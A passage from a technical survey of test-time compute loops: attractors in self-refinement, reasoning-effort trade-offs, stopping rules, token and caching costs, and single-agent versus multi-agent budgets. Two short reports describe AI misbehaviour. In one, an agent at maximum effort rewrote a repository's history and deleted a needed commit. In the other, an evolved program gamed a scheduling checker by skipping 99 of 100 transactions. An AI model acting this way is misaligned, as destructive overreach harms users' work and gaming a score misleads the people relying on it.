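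- no smaller set inside it meets the same conditions.

The experiments covered all 27 combinations of three methods (self-refinement, the reasoning cache and Recursive Self-Aggregation), three models (GPT OSS 120B, Gemma 3 12B and Granite 4.1 8B) and three benchmarks (two sets of mathematics questions and one of game puzzles). Each run made 60 attempts at one problem. On average, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within the first four states, with a range from 23.3% to 88.7%. The rates were highest for Recursive Self-Aggregation, whose states hold twelve answers each.

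A loop should settle on an answer if it is right, so attractors are harmful only when their answers are wrong. To find harmful attractors, Rance and colleagues compared pairs of runs with the same method, model and question. Among pairs in which both runs ended in attractors, 15.4% had exactly one attractor with only wrong answers. Each pair has two attractors, so at least 7.7% of the attractors were wrong even though the same loop had reached a right answer in another run. The true figure may be higher, because this count leaves out pairs in which both attractors were wrong. About 75% of runs ended in attractors, so escaping only the counted failures would raise accuracy by roughly 5.8 points.

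One of their examples shows how a loop gets stuck. On a question about the diagonals of a polygon with 1,001 sides, one run of self-refinement starts with a right answer and keeps it. In another run, the first three answers contain different errors, and every later answer makes the same false claim that a regular polygon must be the worst case.

These findings fit the rising accuracy curves of Recursive Self-Aggregation, because a population can become more accurate while it loses variety if the answer that spreads is right. Mixing can also spread a wrong answer quickly. Venkatraman and colleagues found that on AIME, variety jumped after the first round of combining, then fell steadily, and ended lowest with the largest subsets.

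### How the attractors were detected

Two answers can make the same argument in different words, so Rance and colleagues first had to group similar answers. A small model summarised each answer in four sentences, and an embedding model turned each summary into 256 numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then sorted the answers from three runs into groups averaging about twelve answers each. The researchers counted how often the loop moved from each group to every other group and searched for sets of groups that met the definition.

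They checked the result by generating new next steps from states inside the attractors. Between 92% and 100% of these steps stayed inside, depending on the combination. Coverage stopped rising almost as soon as runs entered an attractor. Repeating the analysis with a different random seed changed the rates by only a few percentage points.

The method still has limits:

- The groups depend on summaries, which can hide a small correction that makes a proof valid.
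- Three runs give 180 answers and about 15 groups, so many of the estimated transition rates rest on few cases.
- For Recursive Self-Aggregation, the analysis tracks single answers and counts a population as trapped when six of its twelve answers are. This assumes that the other answers in the prompt don't change the odds much.
- The experiments include no frontier models.

The effect also depends on the task. On ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of the grid-puzzle sets, only 8% to 26% of single-model runs entered an attractor within four states. Rance and colleagues suggest that in mathematics and games, a model can convince itself that it has met the stated goal, while these puzzles have no explicit rule to argue from.

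### Switching models between calls

If an attractor comes from one model's habits, another model may not share it. Rance and colleagues therefore had the harness pick one of the three models at random for every call. The share of runs that entered an attractor within four states was on average 21.2 points lower than with GPT OSS 120B alone. Rephrasing the question or raising the temperature did not improve coverage as much, so added randomness alone doesn't explain the benefit.

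In one hand-picked case, GPT OSS kept returning 17424, a count that wrongly included some even numbers. Gemma's answer, 132, was worse but came from a different approach. When GPT OSS had to reconcile the two, it identified the inconsistency and gave a new answer, 263. This was still wrong, but the next step produced the correct answer, 69169.

Coverage with mixed models was 3.3 points higher than that of 60 independent answers from the same mixture. GPT OSS alone is a stronger baseline because the other two models are much weaker, and the average gain over 60 of its independent answers is only about 1.9 points. The comparison also counts only attempts at the problem, not critiques or summaries, though Rance and colleagues report similar effects when they compare by price.

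Higher coverage did not by itself improve final accuracy. Switching between models at random also moves the loop away from right answers, and GPT OSS alone had higher final accuracy. The reported accuracy gains come from a variant of Recursive Self-Aggregation that uses GPT OSS for about 83% of calls at the start and 100% by the end. This variant gained 2.2 points on one mathematics set and 2.3 on the game puzzles, and cost about 3.5% less. On ARC-AGI-1, where runs seldom got stuck, mixing the models lowered coverage.

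Zhu and colleagues found a similar link between mixed models and variety in their tree search. On short programming tasks, a single small model produced four distinct branches in fewer than 20% of expansions, while a pool of three models did so in more than 80%. Accuracy rose with the variety of the branches.

### More reasoning in each attempt

Instead of adding rounds, a user can raise the reasoning effort so that the model thinks for longer on each attempt. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at several effort settings. Average scores usually rose with effort, but every model failed some tasks at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks at "extra high" effort that it had failed at "high", but failed eight that it had solved at "high".

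Chance alone can produce such reversals. If a model solves a task half the time at both settings, it will succeed at the lower one and fail at the higher one in a quarter of comparisons. Sun and colleagues therefore also examined 113 software tasks with four runs per setting, and counted a task as lost only if all four higher-effort runs failed. Claude Sonnet 5 still gained 7 tasks and lost 12 between "high" and "extra high", but the researchers describe the rate of reversals as comparable to chance. Higher effort doesn't guarantee success on a task that lower effort solved, but these results don't show that extra thinking reduced the model's chance of solving those tasks.

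A fall in the average score is stronger evidence of harm. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, higher effort lowered Gemini's score on 200 questions from 15.5% to 8.0%, although it raised Sol's from 59.5% to 74.0%. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that more reasoning did not always raise Kimi K3's success rate.

Extra work can cause a run to fail. On a task to remove secrets from a code repository, GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort. At maximum effort, it checked its work more, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit that the final test required.

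### When to stop

A threshold stops the loop once a score is high enough. This works if the score measures what the user wants, but a search tends to find the cases where it doesn't. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports evolutionary searches for a program that schedules 100 database transactions. One program scored more than four times as high as any earlier result by scheduling a single transaction and skipping the other 99. The official checker accepted it, so a threshold could have stopped the search at a useless program.

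Random error causes a similar problem even when the score is unbiased. Suppose every candidate has a true score of 0.6, measured with a standard deviation of 0.13 as in the unit-test example, and the loop stops at 0.8. A single measurement passes by luck about 6% of the time, but at least one of twenty passes about 72% of the time. Measuring a candidate again before stopping prevents most of these false stops.

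A plateau test ends a search when the score has not improved for several rounds. As in the unit-test loop, it can end a search that is stuck at a low score, but it can also end one that is improving slowly. If each round has a 5% chance of improving the score, three rounds in a row will bring no improvement 86% of the time, so a test that waits only three rounds will usually end a search that could still have improved.

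A plateau is a better reason to end one attempt than to end the whole search. FlashEvolve ends an attempt after two or three turns without progress. If an attempt that started from the best program fails to improve on it, the next one must try a substantially different algorithm, and the prompt includes a one-line description of the best program but not its code. These rules need no extra model calls, but in the test by Xu and colleagues, restarting every six turns did just as well. FlashEvolve beat the single long chain by 85 points with five public cases, but with 50 cases the difference was not statistically significant. Restarting seems useful, but FlashEvolve's rule for when to restart has no demonstrated advantage over a fixed schedule.

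A fixed budget simplifies planning and comparison, but it gives easy and hard problems the same number of rounds. The best number also varies with the method. Oved and colleagues recorded 40 independent runs of 200 iterations for each of three evolutionary methods. With a tenth of the total budget, on a task about scheduling work for language-model servers, one method did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations and another with 36 runs of 22. With the full budget, the first method did best with only 60 iterations per run. On a data-transfer task, the method that ranked last with one run ranked first with forty, so a ranking measured at one budget may not hold at another.

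A harness should decide whether to restart by comparing the value of another round of refinement with that of a fresh start, rather than by checking whether the score has stopped rising. If a new attempt has a 5% chance of success and the next refinement has a 3% chance for the same compute, the harness should restart. Both chances usually fall as failures accumulate, because repeated failure suggests that the problem is hard. The harness can only estimate these chances from earlier tasks.

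When a reliable external check is available, stopping at the first success and increasing effort only after a failure avoids much of this guesswork. Sun and colleagues used their recorded runs to simulate a rule that starts at the lowest effort and retries once at the highest if the check fails. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4% compared with always using the highest effort. Part of the gain comes from having a second attempt. On the 113 software tasks, two high-effort attempts solved 79.9% at $6.04 per task, while a low-effort attempt followed by a high-effort one solved 76.8% at $3.80.

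## Where the compute cost rises

A price such as $3.80 per task combines the different resources a loop uses: computation on the provider's chips, tokens that the provider charges for, time, and runs of tools such as test suites. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compares systems on six separate counts: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, delay, independent attempts and calls to outside tools. The method never adds these counts together, because a design that reduces one can increase another.

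### The cost of one model call

Lalan and colleagues estimate the computation in a model call with a standard formula:

FLOPs ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication. A model needs about 2 FLOPs per parameter (weight) for each token it reads or writes, because each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with 70 billion parameters that reads 9,000 tokens and writes 1,000 therefore needs about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOPs, or 1,400 TFLOPs (trillions of FLOPs).

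The formula counts input and output tokens equally, but output tokens take longer to process and cost more. A model can process a prompt's tokens in parallel but has to write its answer one token at a time. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists output tokens at five times the price of input tokens for every model. The formula also leaves out attention, the part of the computation that relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more compute as the prompt gets longer, so the formula underestimates the compute for calls with very long histories.

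### Reading the same history again

Suppose the harness sends the whole history back to the model in every round. If the original prompt has p tokens and each round adds a tokens, round t reads p + (t − 1)a tokens, and T rounds together read

pT + aT(T − 1)/2.

When the model rereads the prompt and all earlier text in every round, the number of prompt tokens it reads grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the number of tokens it reads from earlier rounds grows roughly with the square of that number. With a 2,000-token prompt and 1,000 tokens added per round, the model reads 20,000 + 45,000 = 65,000 tokens over 10 rounds and 80,000 + 780,000 = 860,000 over 40. Four times as many rounds therefore require reading about 13 times as many tokens.

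If the harness instead caps the stored state at 4,000 tokens, each round reads at most 6,000, so the total is at most 60,000 tokens over 10 rounds and 240,000 over 40. The cap saves very little over 10 rounds but 72% over 40. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) makes the same comparison for conversations that add 500 tokens per turn. Sending the full history takes about 6 times as many input tokens as a 4,000-token cap after 100 turns, and 13 times as many after 200.

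Quadratic growth also makes token use hard to predict, because the number of rounds varies between runs. In *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026), the same agent took from 7 to 18 turns on the same task. With the figures above, a 7-round run would read 35,000 tokens and an 18-round run 189,000, or 5.4 times as many.

### What prompt caching changes

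When a model processes a token, it computes numbers called keys and values, which it uses again when processing later tokens. With prompt caching, the provider stores these numbers and reuses them when a later request begins with exactly the same text. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to write text to the cache. Reading it costs a tenth of the input price on most models, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2.

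The bill for a run is the total for all its rounds, with cached tokens charged at the cache-read price, new input tokens at the input or cache-write price, and output tokens at the output price. The table applies Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices to the example's input tokens: $2 per million tokens for normal input, $2.50 for cache writes and $0.10 for cache reads. The capped state changes completely every round, so the harness can cache only the original prompt.

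| Example | Tokens read | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, 10 rounds | 65,000 | $0.13 | $0.03 |
| Capped state, 10 rounds | 60,000 | $0.12 | $0.09 |
| Full history, 40 rounds | 860,000 | $1.72 | $0.18 |
| Capped state, 40 rounds | 240,000 | $0.48 | $0.33 |

With caching, the capped state costs almost twice as much as the full history over 40 rounds, even though the model reads far fewer tokens. The full history becomes more expensive only after about 110 rounds, because caching makes the quadratic term much smaller but doesn't remove it.

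These figures also leave out the cost of producing the new state. A program can assemble a scored archive without a model call, but a summary needs one. If the model writes a fresh 4,000-token summary in each of 40 rounds, the output alone costs $1.60. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) measured this effect in agents that analyse data. When a model rewrote the agent's memory after every step, each prompt stayed at about three times its starting size instead of growing to fourteen times. But because of the extra calls, total input didn't fall, output grew by a factor of 2.3 to 3.5, and the dollar cost rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8.

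A harness can avoid most of this by compacting rarely. *CliffCompaction* (2026) recommends only appending to the history between compactions, so that the cache stays valid for long stretches. The savings then depend on run length. In *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a coding agent without compaction read about twice as many tokens per run as with any compaction method tested. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), which used small models with short context windows, compaction left total token use unchanged. The agent kept working on tasks it would otherwise have abandoned when the window was full, and the cost per solved task fell by 13%.

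A cache can also expire during a run. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes from the start of the last request that used it, so a slow test suite can outlast it. In round 40 of the example, the input normally costs less than one cent. If the cache has expired, the same input costs about ten cents, more than half the input bill for the whole run. Anthropic also offers a one-hour cache, but writing to it costs twice the normal input price.

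Any change near the start of the prompt, such as a new timestamp, has the same effect as an expired cache. On some models, changing the effort setting does too, so following the rule of retrying at higher effort after a failure costs more. Switching to another model is also expensive, because the new model has to process the entire history. *TurnCost* (2026) points out that a cheaper model must therefore beat the stronger model's cached price, not its list price. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 for new input, but reading a history for the first time with Sonnet costs ten times as much as reading it from Opus's cache.

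Caching reduces price and delay, but not the amount of text the provider has to store. The cached keys and values take up more memory as the history grows, and *CacheWise* (2026) describes long coding sessions competing for limited memory on the chips. Cached tokens still count towards the model's context limit.

Caching reduces cost more than it reduces delay. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on web research tasks, with 40 sessions per setting. The best caching method for each model cut costs by 41% to 80%, but the wait for the first token by only 6% to 31%. With GPT-4o, caching the full context made that wait 8.8% longer. Most of the savings came from caching 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions, so the study doesn't show what caching saves in a loop whose history is much longer than its instructions.

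### The cost of several agents

When several agents exchange messages, each of them has to read what the others wrote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi expresses this cost as a number of independent samples, so that a majority vote with the same token budget can serve as the baseline. Suppose that one sample takes c tokens of prompt and ℓ tokens of answer. The share of its tokens that belong to the answer is

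r = ℓ / (c + ℓ).

If K agents each answer once per round for T rounds, they make KT calls. Before they read any messages, those calls cost as much as KT samples. From the second round on, each agent also reads the K − 1 messages that the others wrote in the previous round. This adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ tokens. Dividing by c + ℓ gives a total cost, in samples, of

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r.

Now suppose that every agent reads all messages from all earlier rounds, including its own. Round t then adds K²(t − 1)ℓ tokens, and the total becomes

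KT + K²T(T − 1)r/2.

For example, suppose three agents work for two rounds with a 400-token prompt and 100-token answers, so r is 0.2. The first round uses 3 × 500 = 1,500 tokens. In the second round, each agent also reads two messages, so the round uses 3 × 700 = 2,100 tokens. The total of 3,600 tokens is enough for 7.2 independent samples. The table lists the totals for larger teams with the same r.

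| Agents | Rounds | Samples if agents read the last round | Samples if agents read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 3 | 23 | 30 |
| 10 | 3 | 66 | 90 |
| 5 | 10 | 86 | 275 |
| 10 | 10 | 262 | 1,000 |

In both designs, the number of message tokens the agents read grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. It grows with the square of the number of rounds only if the agents read everything. Five agents that talk for three rounds therefore use enough tokens for a majority vote over at least 23 samples, so a vote over five samples is a weak baseline for them.

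The result depends heavily on r. For five agents and three rounds, the first formula gives 15 + 40r samples, or between 15 and 55. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured a debate of this size among copies of Llama 3.1 8B. It used 19,571 tokens per question, about 22 times as many as a single sample. About two thirds of the debate's tokens were input.

The number of samples equivalent to an exchange also changes if we measure in money. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, one sample in the three-agent example costs $0.0018 and the whole exchange costs $0.012. The exchange therefore costs as much as about 6.7 samples instead of 7.2, because the extra tokens are all input tokens, which are cheaper.

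Under a fixed budget, reading leaves fewer tokens for thinking. If B is the total budget and c is the fixed prompt that every call carries, agents that read everything have

B/(KT) − c − K(T − 1)ℓ/2

tokens left per call on average. With a budget of 30,000 tokens, five agents, three rounds, a 400-token prompt and 100-token messages, each of the 15 calls has 1,100 tokens left. A single agent that makes one call has 29,600. The team as a whole spends 45% of its budget on reading.

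### Measured costs in software work

In *Tokenomics*, Salim, Latendresse and colleagues (2026) measured where a team of agents uses tokens. They studied ChatDev, a system in which copies of a model play roles such as programmer and tester. They ran it with GPT-5 on 30 small software tasks, ranging from printing Fibonacci numbers to writing a chess game.

| Stage | Tasks with this stage | Average share of the task's tokens | Input as a share of the stage's tokens |
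|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 30 | 2.4% | 60.4% |
| Coding | 30 | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Code completion | 6 | 26.8% | 47.7% |
| Code review | 30 | 59.4% | 51.4% |
| Testing | 12 | 10.3% | 60.8% |
| Documentation | 30 | 20.1% | 80.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because each average covers only the tasks that included the stage. Code review took almost seven times as many tokens as writing the first version of the program. During review, a programmer agent and a reviewer agent pass the code back and forth, so the model reads it again each time. Salim and colleagues consider this inefficient, but they didn't measure how much review improved the programs. The study also covers only one system and one model.

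Over all stages, input made up 53.9% of the tokens, visible output 24.4% and private reasoning 21.6%. But if providers charge for reasoning as output, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token, input accounts for only about 19% of the bill, even without caching. Making the agents write and reason less would then save more money than shortening the text they read.

The balance is different for a coding agent that works alone for many rounds. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, with the full history carried forward in every round. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose costs they examined in detail, reading from the cache was the largest expense in every phase, even though one output token costs as much as 50 cached ones at Anthropic's prices. The cost of cached reading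 rose steadily from round to round, while sudden jumps in cost came from new material, such as a long file or test output.

More expensive runs weren't reliably more accurate. Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each problem by cost, and the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. The expensive runs also reopened and edited the same files more often. The extra rounds may still have been useful, since a run that goes wrong early may need more rounds to recover.

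Most models also used more tokens on the 100 problems that all eight failed than on the 230 that all eight solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about two million for Kimi K2. A limit on rounds or tokens therefore saves the most tokens on problems that the agent won't solve anyway. The agents couldn't set such a limit well themselves, because their predictions of their own token use were usually too low and had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use.

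### Compute and runtime in the unit-test loop

Lalan and colleagues applied the FLOPs formula to their unit-test loop.

| Computation | TestGenEvalMini | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Each round with a model call | 3,584 TFLOPs | 812 TFLOPs |
| Final call that writes the test file | 819.2 TFLOPs | 128 TFLOPs |

For a model with 70 billion weights, 3,584 TFLOPs corresponds to 25,600 tokens per round, and 812 TFLOPs to 5,800. All other computation is negligible.

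The first round uses only hand-written rules, so a run of n rounds requires n − 1 model rounds plus the final call. The 62% of HumanEval problems that end after the first round need only 128 TFLOPs each. A second round raises that to 940 TFLOPs, about seven times as much. Most TestGenEvalMini files need at least three rounds, which take 7,987 TFLOPs, and five rounds take 15,155.

Since the cost per model round is constant in these estimates, total compute rises in a straight line. But Lalan and colleagues also report that runtime on TestGenEvalMini climbs steeply in later rounds. The two findings are compatible, for several possible reasons:

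- The problems that remain in later rounds are probably harder. Their files may be longer and their code slower to run than the average file on which the FLOPs estimate is based.
- Tests take time but few FLOPs. With R edge cases and M mutants, each round needs (M + 1)R runs, because every case runs on the original program and on every mutant. With 20 cases and 10 mutants, that is 220 runs. If each takes half a second and they run one after another, the round spends almost two minutes on tests. A mutant with an endless loop runs until the time limit.
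- The steps depend on each other. The executor has to wait for the actor, and the next actor call has to wait for the scores. The delays add up even if every round takes the same time.
- The prompts may grow. The formula assumes that the actor reads the same number of earlier cases in every round. This is right if the harness shows it a full archive of fixed size, but too low if the prompt contains every case so far.

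Lalan and colleagues didn't separate these causes. They also calculated the FLOPs from average lengths instead of measuring them in each round, so the constant number of FLOPs per round is an assumption of the formula. Running a fixed set of files for the same number of rounds, and timing the model calls and tests separately, would show which cause matters most.

### Delay and tool runs

In many agent systems, tools and their environments account for much of the waiting time. *AgentCgroup* (2026) reports that in 144 coding tasks, the model's work took 40% to 45% of the total time, starting the containers and agents 31% to 48%, and running tools 13% to 24%. Doubling the model's speed would therefore shorten such a task by less than a quarter.

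How time divides between the model and its tools depends on the task. In *SPORK* (2026), waiting for tools took 16% of the time on tasks with business databases and 37% on a test that involves searching and reading web pages. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined ten applications, and in half of them the model was not the main source of delay. In an automated research system, running the experiments took 90% of the time.

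A few slow tool calls can cause most of the delay. *TraceLab* (2026) found that coding agents' tool calls took 16.8 seconds on average. With Claude, only 4.9% of calls lasted longer than a minute, but they accounted for 92% of all tool time. A harness that runs a slow test suite less often would save much more time than one that removes quick file reads.

Independent attempts can finish sooner because they can run at the same time. Ten one-minute attempts can finish in about a minute, while a loop of ten one-minute rounds takes ten minutes. A team of agents falls in between, since its members can work in parallel within a round but have to wait for the slowest member before starting the next.

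Parallel calls can cost more, however. In Anthropic's API, a cache entry becomes available only once the first response has started. If a harness sends ten requests with the same long prompt at once, the user may pay full price for that prompt ten times. Sending one request first, and the other nine as soon as its response begins, still saves most of the time and makes the shared prompt cheaper.

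### Which choices reduce which cost

The table compares the main design choices, assuming that the number of rounds stays the same unless the choice changes it.

| Choice | Tokens | Money | Delay | Tool runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after fewer rounds | lower | lower | lower | lower |
| Keep a growing history in the cache | same | lower | usually lower | same |
| Have the model rewrite a short state every round | lower only in long runs | often higher | often higher | same |
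| Let agents read only the last round's messages | lower | lower | lower | same |
| Run independent attempts in parallel | same | same or higher | lower | same |
| Run fewer or faster tests | same | slightly lower | lower | lower if fewer |
| Prepare sandboxes in advance | same | about the same | lower | same |

Many harnesses start a sandbox, the isolated environment in which a tool runs, only after the model has finished writing the tool call. *SpecBox* (2026) proposes preparing the sandbox while the model is still writing, so that the two overlap. This reduces the wait for start-up but does not shorten the tool run.

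Some of these savings can lead to extra work later. In the unit-test loop, testing fewer mutants makes a round faster but the reward noisier. An agent that reads only the last round's messages uses fewer tokens but may repeat an idea the team has already rejected.

Extra work can also reduce the total number of tokens used. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) compares two systems that improve coding agents over twenty generations. The newer one, PCE, has an additional stage that extracts lessons from all the agents so far. This stage used 160 million tokens, but PCE still used only 698 million in total, against 2,786 million for GEA, and it evaluated more task runs. Almost all of the saving came from shorter runs. GEA had 611 runs that used more than a million tokens, while PCE had 94. The token counts alone don't show whether the lessons made the runs shorter, because the two systems also differ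 in other ways.

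## One agent or several on the same budget

A team of agents uses far more tokens than a single answer, but papers that introduce such teams often compare them with one greedy pass. Readers then can't tell whether the agents did better because they communicated or because they made more attempts. When researchers give a single model a comparable budget, most of the team's advantage disappears on question-answering tasks, but teams keep a large lead on some tasks that split into separate parts.

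### Why one greedy pass is a weak baseline

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi writes a team's lead over a single answer as a sum:

team − single answer = (best method without communication − single answer) + (team − best method without communication).

The best method without communication has the same budget as the team, so the first bracket is the gain from extra compute and the second is the gain from communication. A comparison with one greedy pass measures only the sum, which can be positive even when communication makes results worse.

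Nobody knows which method works best without communication between agents, so researchers compare the team with a vote over independent samples. Since a better method may exist, the measured gap can overstate the value of communication but, apart from chance, can't understate it.

To show that communication helped, a study needs a baseline that uses at least as much of the chosen resource as the team. A baseline that uses less is enough to show that communication didn't help, provided it scores at least as high as the team.

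### Five agents in a debate

Debate is a popular way to make copies of a model work together:

1. Each agent answers the question without seeing the others' answers.
2. Each agent reads all the answers from the previous round and answers again.
3. After a fixed number of rounds, the harness takes a majority vote over the latest answers.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested this with five agents on seven question sets, including arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic and common sense. They also took a vote over the answers from step 1, which the agents gave before reading each other's work. That vote needs five model calls, while two rounds of debate need fifteen. The table gives average accuracy over the seven sets.

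| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 72.0% | 62.0% | 67.0% |
| Vote over the five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% | 74.7% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% | 71.5% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% | 69.1% |

Voting alone gained almost 8 points over a single answer. Two rounds of debate then lost about 3 of those points, leaving a gain of 4.5, and longer debates lost more.

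With Qwen, debate's whole loss to the vote comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six sets, the vote averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama, the vote stayed about 2.5 points ahead even without arithmetic. The results are therefore stronger evidence that debate adds nothing to a vote than that it usually lowers accuracy. Results from a larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, are consistent with this. On GSM8K, it scored 75.7% with a single answer, 94.3% with a vote and 94.0% with two rounds of debate.

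Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why discussion between agents may not help. In their model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer and gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total count. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for every agent that gave it.

Suppose every agent starts with a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answers in the next round are right and two are wrong. The counts become 9 and 6, and the chance of a right answer is still 60%. If all five answers are right, the chance rises to 11/15, or 73%, and if fewer than three are right, it falls. Averaged over all possible debates, the chance stays at 60% in every round, so the process is what mathematicians call a martingale.

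Debate can make the final vote less accurate even if each agent stays equally accurate, because it makes their answers more alike. If a question has two possible answers and five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. If they all copy the same agent, the vote is right only 60% of the time.

The theorem assumes that agents count answers without judging the arguments behind them, so a right answer is no more convincing than a wrong one. Only experiments can test whether this is true of real models. In the experiments, the average accuracy of the five agents stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts.

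Choi and colleagues then changed the debate rules to favour right answers. When the harness checked answers against the solution and stopped any agent that was right from changing its answer, Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9%, but a deployed system has no answer key. Two rules that don't need one, including one that lets an agent keep its answer if it agrees with the majority, raised the debate's score to about 76%, still slightly below the plain vote.

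### Equal thinking tokens on multi-hop questions

The vote in that experiment used fewer tokens than the debate. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) instead gave single-agent and multi-agent systems the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while it reasons, excluding the prompt and the final answer. Their questions require several facts, each found using the one before. An invented example is "When was the university founded where the architect of the city's oldest bridge studied?" A model must identify the bridge, then its architect, then the university, and then the founding date.

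They used two sets of such questions, FRAMES and the four-step part of MuSiQue, and four models: Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A single agent received the whole budget in one call. Five kinds of team had to divide it:

- Sequential: a planner breaks the question into steps, and each worker does one step and passes its result on.
- Subtasks: a planner creates separate subtasks, and workers solve them in parallel.
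- Roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all work on the full question.
- Debate: two agents answer and then criticise each other's answers.
- Ensemble: several agents answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

In the first four designs, another model call produces the final answer from the agents' work. The table gives average accuracy over the eight combinations of model and question set.

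| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
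| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, most teams outperform the single agent. From 500 tokens up, the single agent has the highest average, although at 10,000 tokens it leads three of the teams by less than a point.

The teams' lead at 100 tokens may not reflect better use of the budget, which is too small for a team or a single agent to reason much. Debate beat the single agent by about 14 points with the two Gemini models but by only 2 with the other two models. Google treats the thinking budget as a guide, so Gemini can exceed it, and a team has several calls in which to do so. On MuSiQue with a budget of 100, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent wrote 124 words of visible reasoning per question, while the debate wrote 512.

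The budget is an upper limit that a model doesn't have to reach, and the teams wrote more than the single agent at high budgets too. With 10,000 tokens available on FRAMES, a single Qwen3 agent used 1,307 thinking tokens on average and scored 26.3%, while the debate used 4,061 and scored 24.0%. Even the ties at the bottom of the table therefore come from teams that used more tokens. Counting the text that agents read would make the difference in tokens larger.

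Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, is an exception. On MuSiQue, debate beat the standard single agent at every budget, and by 3 to 5 points at budgets of 500 tokens or more. The single agent's prompt may explain part of this gap. When Tran and Kiela told the agent to list ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering, it matched debate at 2,000 tokens but not at the other budgets.

The sequential team and the single agent also answered partly different questions correctly. On 1,175 MuSiQue questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, both were right on 265, only the single agent on 124, and only the team on 72. When only the team was right, it had considered about twice as many people, places and other entities. But in 23 of the 124 cases where only the single agent was right, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

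### What information theory can prove

Tran and Kiela support their results with a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single agent can read, and M the messages that agents write from C. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. Because the messages depend on Y only through C,

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C).

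The messages M therefore can't contain more information about the answer than the original material C. An ideal reader of C makes no more errors than an ideal reader of M, since anyone who has C could write the same messages and apply the team's rule to them.

The argument holds for ideal readers but not for models with limited computation. The product of two eight-digit numbers is fully determined by those numbers, so writing down the partial products adds no information, but it helps a person find the answer more reliably. Similarly, a message from another agent can make an answer easier to compute without adding information.

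Majority voting shows the same limit. Additional samples from the same prompt contain no new information about the answer, yet voting over them raises accuracy. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a related theorem for agents that all read the same prompt, and points out that it doesn't determine whether debate or voting will do better with the same number of tokens, which only an experiment can settle.

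### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results from nine studies, including the two above, covering 516 team configurations. Across 474 comparisons with a baseline that was either sampled or held to an equal limit, the teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and did no better than the baseline in 74% of the comparisons.

Five of the studies report both a greedy pass and a sampled baseline, which allows 318 direct comparisons. Teams beat the greedy pass in 123 of these, but in 53 of the 123 they did not beat the sampled baseline. By the paper's main estimate, only 15 of those 53 wins over the greedy pass were clearly larger than chance.

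One of the nine studies, *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026), compared automatically designed teams with self-consistency and found that the generated designs were often more complex without being more useful. According to the audit, these teams scored 0.7 points below a greedy pass and 4.1 below a vote over five samples. The second gap may be overstated, because the audit used the highest baseline scores available. Teams designed by human experts did better than the generated ones and cost less on one dataset.

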